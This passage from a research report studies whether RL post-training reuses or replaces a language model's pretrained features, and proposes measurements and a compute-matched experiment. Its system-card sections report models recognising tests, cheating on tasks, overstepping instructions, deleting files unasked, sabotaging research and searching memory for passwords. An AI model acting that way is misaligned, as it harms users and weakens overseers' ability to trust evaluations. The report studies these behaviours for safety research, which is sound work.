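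**The share of the gain recovered from base features.** If $S$ stands for a score, the recovered share is

$$\frac{S_{hybrid} - S_{base}}{S_{RL} - S_{base}}$$

where the hybrid is the base model with its own features steered, as in the experiments of Venhoff and colleagues. This quantity has a direct link to behavior. Their figures come from finished models, though, and a trend requires the same calculation at many checkpoints. Early checkpoints will give noisy results. If RL has added only 2 points so far, an error of 1 point in the hybrid's score moves the recovered share by 50 percentage points. A falling share is also ambiguous, because the steering vectors may simply be too crude, as they may have been in the larger models. Repeating the test with more vectors at each checkpoint would help to rule that out.

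**Damage from disabling the base circuit.** Of the three trends, this one best distinguishes addition from replacement. It ranks below the other two because it covers only circuits that researchers have already found, and because only one of its two possible results is clear. If disabling the old circuit barely hurts the RL-trained model's performance, other components must be solving the problem. A large drop is ambiguous, because the old circuit may still be solving the problem or may only be processing the question for a new circuit that solves it.

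Distance from the base policy is a poor guide to whether pretrained mechanisms persist, because RL can produce almost any distance just by selecting among answers the base model already gives. Many runs already track a distance of this kind, since the usual RL objective includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, as described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a base model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and RL only discards the wrong answers. The right answers keep their relative frequencies, and each becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so the KL divergence is exactly $\ln(1/p)$. That is 2.8 if the base model succeeds once in 16 attempts and 13.8 if it succeeds once in a million.

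The size of the weight update ranks lower still, because both small and large updates can redirect a computation or leave it intact. In some short runs the update follows a nearly straight line through training, which makes it easy to extrapolate, but the forecast would be about the weights rather than the mechanisms. Benchmark scores come last because all the hypotheses are meant to explain why scores rise, so a further rise would not distinguish between them.

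### How the choice of axis changes the forecast

Suppose someone measures the first quantity properly and finds an unexplained share of 1% at the end of a run with a compute ratio of 0.0003. What should we expect at a ratio of 1?

If every tenfold increase in compute adds one percentage point, the share would rise to about 4.5% over the roughly 3.5 tenfold increases between 0.0003 and 1. That would be reassuring, because nearly all of the model's activity would still be made of old features. If the share instead grows in proportion to compute, it reaches 100% at a ratio of 0.03, and the formula gives an impossible 3,333% at a ratio of 1. The curve would have to bend somewhere, and we couldn't tell from the data where. Growth with the square root of compute falls between the two.

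| Compute ratio | One point per tenfold increase | Square root of compute | Proportional to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.0003 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.003 | 2% | 3.2% | 10% |
| 0.03 | 3% | 10% | 100% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 58% | Impossible |

The three laws agree at the measured point. At a tenth of the compute they differ by at most 0.3 points, which is probably less than the noise from retraining a dictionary, so earlier checkpoints of the same run are unlikely to show which law holds. A run ten times larger could, because the laws' predictions at that scale range from 2% to 10%. If the same trend held for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose ratio was very roughly 0.006 in operations, that model should show about 2.3% under the logarithmic law and 20% under the proportional one.

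This mistake can be easy to make on a logarithmic axis. Proportional growth looks almost flat there for several tenfold increases and then rises steeply, so a researcher who stops during the flat part may conclude that nothing is happening.

Compute may also be the wrong variable to extrapolate over. In the earlier examples, the run at a ratio of 0.0003 took 2,000 steps, and the one at a ratio of 1 took only about 8,200. If the unexplained share grows in proportion to the number of weight updates, it would reach about 4% in the second run, leaving the model nearly unchanged. Growth in proportion to compute would instead mean a completely transformed model. Runs that vary batch size and step count separately could show which variable gives the more regular trend.

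### Abrupt transitions

All of these forecasts assume that the quantity keeps changing as it has so far. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an RL run in which that assumption fails. The paper introduces a programming language based on Manufactoria, an old browser game about sorting robots by the colored tapes they carry. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems, even with 128 attempts at each.

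RL with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as expected when every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. That reward stopped improving after about 100 steps, when fully correct programs were still extremely rare. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, the model wrote fully correct programs less than 1% of the time, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. A line or sigmoid fitted to the first 400 steps would have given almost no indication of this rise.

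Some of this suddenness comes from the way success is scored. When a program needs many correct steps in a row, steady gains on each step can produce a jump in the rate of complete success, as in the earlier example of a ten-step solution. RL amplifies the effect. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 0.01% of the time has at least one correct attempt to learn from on about one problem in 600. At a 1% success rate, that rises to about one in seven, and at 10% to four in five. So a jump in the score can come from a gradual change in old components, and doesn't by itself show that a new mechanism has formed.

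The opposite can also happen, when the score hides an internal change. Khatri and colleagues' pass rate is an average over 1,000 problems, so it would be smooth even if the model mastered each problem suddenly but at a different time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that attention heads can specialise over short intervals, and that internal and behavioral transitions needn't coincide or be equally abrupt.

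The best-studied case is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the network's features as rotating to align with the task's structure, a change that can't be seen from the training loss alone. Sun and colleagues' model didn't memorise first, so it resembles grokking mainly in its long plateau and sudden jump.

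### Early signs of a transition

A model can keep learning while its reward is flat. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a simplified model that trains on a mixture of short and long problems. While the reward on the long problems is close to zero, the few successes there are mostly lucky guesses and teach the model nothing useful. But training on the short problems keeps sharpening the internal features that both kinds need, even long after the reward on the short ones has stopped rising. Success on the long problems then comes quickly. Tracking the features in such a run would give advance warning of that improvement while the scores on both kinds of problem were still flat.

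The simplest early sign is partial credit. A program that passes seven tests out of ten gets no reward under a pass-or-fail rule, but the number of tests passed may rise well before the first complete success. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, partial credit did rise first, but it stalled hundreds of steps before the jump in complete successes, so it showed that progress was possible but not when it would come. Performance on easier versions of a task may be more useful when the easier and harder problems share steps.

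Components of a circuit can also appear before the circuit works. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. It relies on other heads that attend to the previous token, and those form first. In networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face, accuracy plateaus and then jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the jump as the moment when the network's output becomes able to use a structure that has been forming during the plateau. Researchers who know the finished circuit can track such parts as they develop. But the worrying case in a large RL run is a mechanism nobody has seen before, and researchers won't know which of its parts to track.

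That makes general-purpose warning signals attractive, but their record is mixed. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, derives a ratio from a network's internal activity, without labels or test questions, and reports that it detects the start of both useful structure and collapse many epochs before ordinary metrics change. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which predicts the timing of transitions within individual training runs, also tried a label-free indicator, but it failed a confirmation test. The paper criticises earlier work on such indicators for not reporting how far ahead the warnings came or how often they were false.

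The unexplained share could also serve as a general-purpose signal, since a fresh dictionary might detect a new feature before it is strong enough to affect the score. Researchers would have to measure it on tasks where the model still fails, because the new feature may never be active on problems it already solves. They would also need closely spaced checkpoints. Du and colleagues saved one every 50 steps, but most of the change in their run was over by the first.

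## What can runs inside AI companies show?

All of these forecasts lack measurements from a run with a compute ratio near 1, and only the companies that carry out such runs can supply them. A developer has the base model, so it can look for a feature before post-training begins. It can save as many checkpoints of the RL run as it can store. It also knows the compute ratio and which tasks the model trained on. The tasks matter because a feature may grow simply because what it represents came up often in them. Outsiders usually have none of this for a commercial model. For an open model, they tend to have the base and final versions but few checkpoints in between.

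Developers already watch how their models change during training. Anthropic evaluates several checkpoints of a new model and considers trends during training when it judges the risks, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the company's tests of that model. Unless otherwise noted, the card's results come from the final checkpoint, so readers mostly see results from the end of training.

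### Two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The fullest published comparison of features within one commercial model's training is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers trained one SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training. They checked that its reconstruction error and number of active features stayed stable on other snapshots, then used the frozen SAE to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. For each of several sets of prompts, they averaged each feature's activity over all tokens and ranked the features by how much that average changed between the two.

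Four of the sets were honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Several features for fake or fictional material were among the ten that grew most. These are the ranks of the four that Anthropic singled out, with a dash for anything outside the top ten:

| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
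|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

On the synthetic honeypots, the researchers measured only the prompt, so the growth there can't be a reaction to the model saying that it is being tested. The rest of that top ten includes a feature for cautious refusals, but also features for JavaScript, word fragments and the colons after field names in data files.

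The features hardly changed on pretraining-style documents. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but the changes were mostly in features for chat layout. Some features weakened on the honeypots, including one for mystical and often harmful AI characters.

To find out whether the features that grew affect behaviour, the researchers suppressed them, along with other directions that seemed related to recognising a test. On 100 synthetic honeypots, the unmodified model never misbehaved, and it mentioned being tested over 80% of the time. Suppressing some of the directions raised misbehaviour to at most 8% or 9%, while steering along ten random features left it at zero. In an earlier snapshot, suppressing almost any of the directions eliminated mentions of testing, and misbehaviour rose by more than in the final model. The same directions therefore influenced the same behaviour at both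 points in training, which is better evidence of continuity than the rankings because it concerns what the features do. But in 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier snapshot, leaving out those that mentioned testing, the four features only weakly predicted which were misaligned.

They also compared the snapshots' outputs, using a method called logit diff amplification. Logits are the scores a model gives each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The method exaggerates the difference between two models:

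$$\ell_{amplified} = \ell_{final} + \alpha\,(\ell_{final} - \ell_{earlier})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the final model, and setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles every change since the earlier model. The amplified model more often mentioned that it was being tested, and often did so sooner. The method needs no dictionary, so it has no bias towards old features, but it can't show which mechanism produced a difference in the outputs.

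Anthropic concluded that the model may already have been able to recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition then became more salient. In this report's terms, that is reweighting. The researchers say they don't yet understand the mechanisms behind the effect and suggest circuit-finding as a next step.

### What the comparison leaves out

Anthropic doesn't say how much RL took place between the two snapshots, or how far into post-training the early one was. Post-training also included other techniques, such as a new pipeline for safety training, and any of them could have caused the growth. The synthetic honeypots closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic used in training, and that resemblance alone might explain the growth on those prompts.

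The comparison also began after post-training had started, so it can't show whether the base model had these features. A feature for fake content very probably dates from pretraining, given how much people write about hoaxes and fraud, but that is a guess. Running the same SAE on the base model would have been an easy way to check.

The study could easily have missed a new mechanism. One published feature is number 1,016,802, which suggests a dictionary of over a million directions, large enough to reconstruct many new features from old ones. Averaging over tokens also dilutes any feature that matters at only one point in a long task. The stable reconstruction error is the closest thing to a measurement of the unexplained share in a commercial model, but Anthropic gives no figure for it and does not describe a newly trained dictionary for comparison.

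Anthropic wanted to know how far it could trust its own safety tests. The study is useful for that, but it is weak evidence about persistence. Old features would grow under reweighting, but they would also grow under addition if the new machinery were somewhere else, such as in the model's coding ability. The most important result for this question is the near absence of change on pretraining text, which makes wholesale replacement after the early snapshot unlikely.

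### Claude Mythos Preview and its base model

The true base model appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, largely because of its skill at hacking. Early versions sometimes took drastic steps in coding sessions, such as deleting files without being asked, and the researchers wanted to know why.

They gave the base model and the final model the same transcripts and compared their activity along directions chosen beforehand. Directions for emotions were mostly about equally active in both. Directions for traits linked to rigour, such as being cautious or analytical, were more active in the final model. We would expect this from the persona selection model, but the comparison could have found little else, because every direction stood for a familiar human emotion or trait.

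In a second test, the researchers took transcripts of misaligned behaviour, cut them off just before the bad action, and had each model continue. The final model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the base model, but it concealed things and took destructive actions slightly less often. The base model could therefore already produce many of these behaviours before post-training. Anthropic warns that the transcripts came from post-trained models and may already make the bad action more likely, and that it is hard to define how a base model would naturally behave as a coding agent.

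The finding most directly relevant to persistence, reported in only a few sentences, is that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. The researchers therefore couldn't attribute changes in behaviour simply to features becoming more or less active. They also found no clear correlation between a feature's effect and how far its activity had shifted. These changes in the effects of existing features suggest recombination.

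Another result from the same investigation suggests that a feature's steering effect could change after post-training even if no connection had changed. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and similar secrets. Suppressing a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced the searching because the model went about the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature also reduced it, because the model noticed the danger and refused. In other settings, moderate amplification made bad behaviour more common and strong amplification made it rarer. When a feature behaves this way, the same amount of steering can have opposite effects depending on how active the feature already is. Post-training could therefore change the result of a steering experiment merely by raising the feature's usual level. To distinguish a raised level from a changed connection, we would need the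 whole response curve at both checkpoints. Anthropic published the curve for this one feature in one version of the model, and did not report how many features' effects changed.

The researchers had more success searching the training data for key phrases from an unwanted behaviour. They sometimes found training examples that had reinforced something very similar. Only someone with access to the training tasks can run this kind of search.

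Anthropic also monitored features during post-training. It periodically sampled transcripts, recorded the peak activity of selected features in each, and flagged transcripts in the top 1% relative to a reference set. It did this to catch misbehaviour, but a company that can do this has most of what it needs to plot a feature's activity over a frontier RL run.

For more recent models, the published comparisons are less useful here. Lindsey (2026) cites two in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both comparisons are between released models, which may differ in pretraining as well as RL, so neither isolates the effect of RL. The Sonnet 5 card lists no section comparing features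 across snapshots.

### Giving up on a complete account

Lindsey was explaining a change in the goals of Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and tracing its causes. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, as Smith describes.

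Checking every mechanism in the base model against the RL-trained model would be the most satisfying way to settle the question, but that is unlikely to happen soon. Researchers can still test whether a single circuit performs the same function after RL without a full inventory. AI companies have the best checkpoints for such tests, but they now have less reason to run them. Monitoring depends on accurately identifying what the model represents now, and it makes little difference whether the representation came from pretraining or from RL.

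Translating a model's activity into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe its activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and now runs production monitors built on tools of this kind, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools aren't well suited to testing persistence, because a description conveys what the activity represents, and quite different circuits can produce the same representation. Because the descriptions have to use ordinary words, they may also present a new feature as a blend of old ones.

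In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports from work at the company Goodfire that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, without using a learned dictionary of features. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. If it is right, comparing checkpoints becomes much easier, because each neuron keeps its position in the network through RL and researchers can see directly whether what it does has changed.

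### What kinds of access would help

Outsiders can learn something from a company's runs without access to its best model. The options below go roughly from the least a company would have to give up to the most. Companies rarely explain what they would object to in each, so most of the objections here are inferred from their behavior. For example, a passage from the card for Claude Fable 5, quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* thread, describes safeguards that make Claude less useful for developing frontier language models. A company that withholds such help from paying customers is unlikely to publish its training recipe.

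OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tracks a behavioural measure over two frontier RL runs, so companies can release curves of this kind. A similar curve for an internal measure could show whether features keep drifting as RL continues, and whether the drift speeds up. However, the company chooses the run, the layer, the text and the features. With a million features to pick from, it could accurately plot a hundred that never moved. Committing to the measure before the run would mostly solve this. Companies would probably object to publishing the horizontal axis, because it reveals how much they spend on RL.

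Outside researchers working on site with access to the weights could switch off a base-model circuit at successive checkpoints and look for new mechanisms anywhere in the model. Anthropic has let outsiders in before, though to study other subjects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Fable 5.1 for its ability to speed up AI research, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to an assessment METR published in November 2026 of how far AI is accelerating research at Anthropic.

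Researchers can join a company's research programme without getting this kind of access. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents a crosscoder of the kind Shportko and colleagues used, with features reserved for each model. The tool would be well suited to studying a large RL run. But it came from the Anthropic Fellows programme, whose published interpretability research uses only open models, and its developers had not yet applied it to a frontier model.

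Time is also a problem, because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). Averaging the model's activity over a turn reduces the number but loses detail. A language model given the features of one turn picked that turn out of ten 95% of the time with ordinary features, but 74% of the time with averaged ones. Visitors would depend on the company's tools, and probably on its staff. The company could also limit which checkpoints visitors saw and what they published, and nobody else could repeat their work. Companies are likely to object to the security risk and to outsiders learning how the training works.

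A company could publish the feature directions of two SAEs, one for the base model and one for the RL-trained model, without releasing either model's weights. Outsiders could then check whether each direction from the RL-trained model is close to a base-model direction or to a mixture of a few of them. They would also need a second base-model SAE, trained with a different random seed, as a control. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their trained translators, but for open models, whose weights anyone can already download.

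A feature's direction alone doesn't show what the feature does, so comparing directions would do little to separate reweighting from recombination. The company could also leave out inconvenient features, or make the base dictionary so large that nothing looks new. It might object that the directions reveal something about the model's design. Applying the same secret rotation $Q$ to both dictionaries would partly address this while preserving every comparison, because $(Qu)\cdot(Qv) = u \cdot v$. The number of entries in each vector would still reveal the model's width.

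**Release of older checkpoints.** A company could release the base model, a few checkpoints from the RL run and the final version of a model it no longer sells. Anyone could then run and repeat nearly every test described so far. But older models probably had less RL, so finding reuse in them might add little to the open experiments. Cursor is an exception, because Composer 1.5 already used more compute for post-training than for pretraining. Composer 2 started from an open model, so outsiders already have its starting point. Cursor would need to add a checkpoint from just after continued pretraining and some from the RL run.

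Developers have better grounds for objecting here than anywhere else. They can't recall weights once they have released them. Base models and early snapshots lack some or all of the final safeguards, and the earlier Sonnet 4.5 snapshot misbehaved more than the final one. Anthropic treats preventing weight theft as one of its protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. These objections are strongest for the most capable models, whose checkpoints would also be the most informative.

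### The smallest useful disclosure

A company could publish evidence that would change the debate without releasing its weights, tasks or features. It would need four checkpoints from one large run: the base model, the model just before RL, the model after a tenth of the RL compute, and the model at the end. It would train a dictionary on each checkpoint, using the same dictionary size, layer and mixture of text. The mixture has to include rollouts, or the base model's dictionary will do badly on them just because the text is unfamiliar. Training a second dictionary on the base model with a different seed would show how much two dictionaries differ by chance.

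For each checkpoint, the company would publish five numbers:

- the compute ratio so far
- the share of the model's activity that the base dictionary fails to reconstruct
- the share that the checkpoint's own dictionary fails to reconstruct (for the base model, this is the second dictionary)
- the model's score on held-out tasks when the base dictionary's reconstruction replaces its real activity
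- the same score with the checkpoint's own dictionary

That makes twenty numbers. The scores are included because reconstruction error can have little to do with behaviour. The checkpoint just before RL separates the effects of RL from those of SFT. The checkpoint at a tenth of the compute shows roughly how the unexplained share grows with compute. For example, a share that ended at 20% would be 2% at that checkpoint if it grew in proportion to compute, and about 6% if it grew with the square root of compute.

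If the final compute ratio is above 1 and the base dictionary still does about as well as the final model's own on both measures, addition and replacement become much less likely, at least at that layer. If the base dictionary's score collapses during RL while the other's stays about the same, reuse has probably broken down. Neither result would separate reweighting from recombination. The test is informative only if the dictionaries are small enough that the base one could fail, so the company should fix their size in advance, along with the layer and the text.

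The compute ratio is probably the number a company would least like to publish. A range, such as 0.1 to 1 or above 1, would be enough if the company states whether it counts operations or GPU-hours. An outside evaluator could check the range against the training logs without making the logs public.

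## What experiment could decide between the hypotheses?

Outside researchers can't afford an RL run that uses as much compute as a commercial model's pretraining. But they can still reach an RL-to-pretraining compute ratio of 1 by pretraining a model with so little compute that they can afford to match it with RL. The experiment proposed here would do this for a grid of models. No one has run it, and its costs are estimates.

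### The grid

The grid has nine base models, covering three sizes (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and three amounts of pretraining (20, 60 and 200 billion tokens). Each then gets RL until the compute ratio reaches 1, and the three with the least pretraining continue to 3. Every run saves checkpoints at ratios of 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and so on, roughly evenly spaced in the logarithm of compute. Saving one every 1,000 steps of a 30,000-step run would instead put the first checkpoint at a ratio of about 0.03, far beyond the ratio most published studies reach.

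Within a single run, the ratio, the number of rollout tokens and the number of weight updates all rise together, so one run can't show which of them matters. Comparing runs across the grid separates the ratio from the number of rollout tokens. For example, 15 billion rollout tokens bring a model pretrained on 20 billion tokens to a ratio of 1, but a model pretrained on 200 billion to only 0.1. Repeating a run or two with batches four times larger would separate the number of updates from the other two. The learning rate should stay constant, because shrinking it towards zero can create a false plateau, as it did in the 600-step run by Du and colleagues.

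Nine base models can come from fewer than nine pretraining runs. In their test on mathematical text, Shen and colleagues pretrained one 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. At various points in that run, they branched off and lowered the learning rate over a further 5 billion tokens, which gave them 14 base models.

RL should start directly from the base models, because an SFT stage would make it harder to tell what RL can do to a base model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL, using a 1-billion-parameter model they had pretrained themselves. On GSM8K, RL from a base checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Their explanation is that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during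 SFT, so RL mainly refined them.

At each checkpoint, researchers would measure the three quantities that best separate the hypotheses: the activity that only a fresh dictionary can reconstruct, the share of RL's gain that base features can recover, and the damage from disabling the base model's circuit.

### What it would cost

The cheapest cell of the grid is the 1-billion-parameter model with 20 billion tokens of pretraining. At six operations per parameter per token for pretraining and eight for RL, 15 billion rollout tokens match the pretraining:

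$$6 \times 10^{9} \times (20 \times 10^{9}) = 1.2 \times 10^{20}$$

$$8 \times 10^{9} \times (15 \times 10^{9}) = 1.2 \times 10^{20}$$

An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, pretraining this model would take about 80 GPU-hours. RL uses chips much less efficiently, and at 5% of peak speed the RL stage would take about 670 GPU-hours. Even 5% may be optimistic, because Shen and colleagues needed about 160 GPU-hours for 2,000 RL steps on a 50-million-parameter chess model, which is about 1% of peak speed or less. At 1%, the RL stage would take 3,300 GPU-hours, or about $6,700 at $2 an hour.

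The table gives the GPU-hours each cell would need to reach a ratio of 1, assuming that RL runs at 5% of peak speed.

| Parameters | 20 billion tokens | 60 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 670 | 2,000 | 6,700 |
| 3 billion | 2,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| 8 billion | 5,300 | 16,000 | 53,000 |

These add up to about 112,000 GPU-hours. Continuing the first column to a ratio of 3 adds 16,000, and pretraining adds about 10,000. The total is roughly 140,000 GPU-hours, or 650,000 if RL runs at only 1% of peak speed. That is too much for most university groups but comparable to what Khatri and colleagues used to study RL scaling.

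Finding enough tasks may be harder than finding the chips. If rollouts average 1,000 tokens and each question gets 16 attempts, the cell that uses the least compute needs about 940,000 questions to avoid repeats, and the 200-billion-token cells need over 9 million each. Once every attempt succeeds, further training raises the compute ratio but teaches the model nothing more. So a program would have to generate most of the tasks and make them harder as the model improves.

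Some existing runs may already have passed a ratio of 1. Bansal and colleagues' settings allow ten passes over about 80,000 questions with 32 attempts at each, or about 26 million rollouts. If the run used all ten passes and a rollout averaged 300 tokens including the question (a guess), the ratio was about 3 for the checkpoint with 4 billion tokens of pretraining and about a quarter for the one with 50 billion. Bansal and colleagues measured accuracy but did not compare features or circuits. Shen and colleagues' chess runs spent $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ operations on RL and $6.5 \times 10^{16}$ to $6.5 \times 10^{19}$ on pretraining, so some runs that started from lightly pretrained models probably passed 1 too. Shen and colleagues have released models and code, and examining the features and circuits in those models would take little compute and could serve as a pilot.

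### Why the cheapest cell isn't enough

A model pretrained on 20 billion tokens has seen about a thousandth as much text as Qwen2.5, but it can still learn from RL. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, RL raised the GSM8K accuracy of even a checkpoint pretrained on 4 billion tokens from about 2% to 18%. The unusually large share of mathematics in the pretraining mix helped. RL worked less well on the harder MATH problems.

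A new circuit in such a model may only make up for weak pretraining, in which case we would learn little from it about a frontier model.

Comparing models of different sizes helps to show whether new features make up for weak pretraining or result from the amount of RL. A larger model trained on the same text usually learns to predict it better, so it starts RL with more mechanisms in place. Suppose RL at a ratio of 1 produces many new features in the 1-billion-parameter model, fewer at 3 billion and almost none at 8 billion. Then the new features were probably making up for weak pretraining, and we would expect few of them in a frontier model. If their number holds steady or grows with size, the amount of RL is the more likely cause.

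But size alone may not be enough. When Bansal and colleagues pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens as a smaller one, it scored higher on MATH both before and after RL, but its gain from RL was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain substantially. Pretraining data may therefore matter more than model size, which is why the grid also varies pretraining tokens. Researchers could plot the results against pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts held-out text. In the chess models, loss predicted performance after RL very well, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value.

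### The controls

A change that appears during RL isn't necessarily a result of RL. Each control removes another explanation.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining with equal compute | Features change this much under any further training |
| SFT on the same tasks | The change comes from the tasks' content and not from RL |
| RL from random weights | RL would have arrived at the base model's circuit anyway |
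| Repeated seeds | The result is an accident of one run |
| A task family missing from pretraining | The "new" mechanism was in the base model all along |

**Continued pretraining** needs almost no extra compute for most of the grid. A ratio of 1 doubles the pretraining tokens, and a run that continues to 200 billion tokens passes both 40 and 120 billion on the way. But pretraining takes much larger steps than RL. Bansal and colleagues used a peak learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ for pretraining and $10^{-6}$ for RL. The same compute will therefore move the weights much further in pretraining than in RL, so one copy should continue pretraining at RL's learning rate.

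**SFT on the same tasks** is a control that Shi and colleagues have already used. When they repeated their comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT again produced more features specific to the tuned model than RL did. In the proposed experiment, SFT would show what the measurements look like when training disturbs a model substantially. Bansal and colleagues found that SFT lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them about the same.

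**RL from random weights** would serve as a control. If it produces much the same circuit as the base model has, then finding that circuit after RL on the pretrained model is weak evidence of persistence, because RL might have rebuilt it. The control also tests the measurement methods, since every mechanism in the control model is new and a method that reports mostly base-model features there has failed.

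RL is difficult to start from a random network. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models that almost never produced a target behaviour before RL failed to learn it, even with a denser reward. A random network writing free text would do no better, so this control needs a task with few possible answers, such as choosing a chess move from a list.

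Repeated seeds matter most for weak models. Some of Bansal and colleagues' RL runs failed to improve when they started from checkpoints with less than 10 billion tokens of pretraining. Good and bad runs had nearly identical reward curves on the training questions and differed only on held-out questions. Bansal and colleagues reported the runs that worked, which is reasonable for a study of what RL can achieve, but this experiment should report every run. Two extra seeds for the six cells that need the least compute would add about 45,000 GPU-hours, assuming the GPUs run at 5% of peak speed.

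**A task family missing from pretraining** is the only control that gives RL a clear incentive to build a new mechanism. Chess would suit this too, because a program can find and delete documents that contain chess notation. When pretraining their own models, Shen and colleagues deleted every game that passed through a position in the later training or test puzzles. If the prompt lists about 30 legal moves, a model that knows nothing about chess will pick the best one about once in 30 tries. At least one of 16 attempts will then succeed on about 42% of puzzles, so RL will have some successes to learn from.

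The base model will still know how to compare items in a list and follow rules, so RL could teach it to solve the puzzles by recombining those skills. An invented language, like the one in the letter-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, is a useful second family because the pretraining data contains none of it for a filter to miss. The last control is the null step, which retrains the dictionary on an unchanged base model.

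### What researchers can already use

Several developers have released base models along with their training data and at least one checkpoint from after RL. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares three such model families stage by stage: OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Apertus 1.5, from a Swiss project. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes another, trained on AMD chips.

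| Model | Where RL comes | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | Last, after SFT and DPO | None of the RL starts from the base model |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | After SFT | DPO and another alignment stage follow, so the final model is the wrong one to use |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero, 7 billion | Directly after the base model | The base model saw reasoning traces |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 Think, 32 billion | Last, after SFT and DPO | The base model saw reasoning traces |
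| Instella-MoE, 16 billion | Last, after SFT and DPO | The final stage combines RL with distillation from several teachers |

The RL-Zero models are closest to what the experiment needs. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) removed any RL questions that overlapped with the pretraining or mid-training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists six of these models, which cover mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix. Ai2 trained two of the six for more steps, and comparing the shorter and longer runs would be an easy start.

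However, Ai2's base model isn't a clean starting point for this experiment, because Ai2 included reasoning traces in mid-training to prepare the model for post-training. Researchers could instead run RL from one of the checkpoints Ai2 released from before mid-training.

If a model release includes too few RL checkpoints, researchers can rerun the training and save their own. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes repeating the later stages of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 16 A100s, an older chip, and saving a checkpoint every 200 RL steps.

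Olmo 3.1 Think 32B had the largest RL budget in these families. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers resumed their RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, making extra passes over the same data. This extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 12% of the roughly 977,000 used for the main pretraining stage. Including the original RL run, which took about five days, would raise the share to 14% if it used the same number of GPUs. Both shares are at least three times DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

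Counted in operations, the ratio is a good deal lower, because hardware runs much more slowly when generating rollouts than when pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues measured about 1% of peak speed for rollouts in a benchmark, compared with about 41% for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model. The extra training still changed the model, raising its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1. Outsiders could compare the base model, the checkpoint just before RL, and the versions before and after the extra training without any company's cooperation.

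### How to read the results

The table lists possible results at a ratio near 1, assuming, unless otherwise noted, that RL has clearly improved performance and the controls worked.

| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
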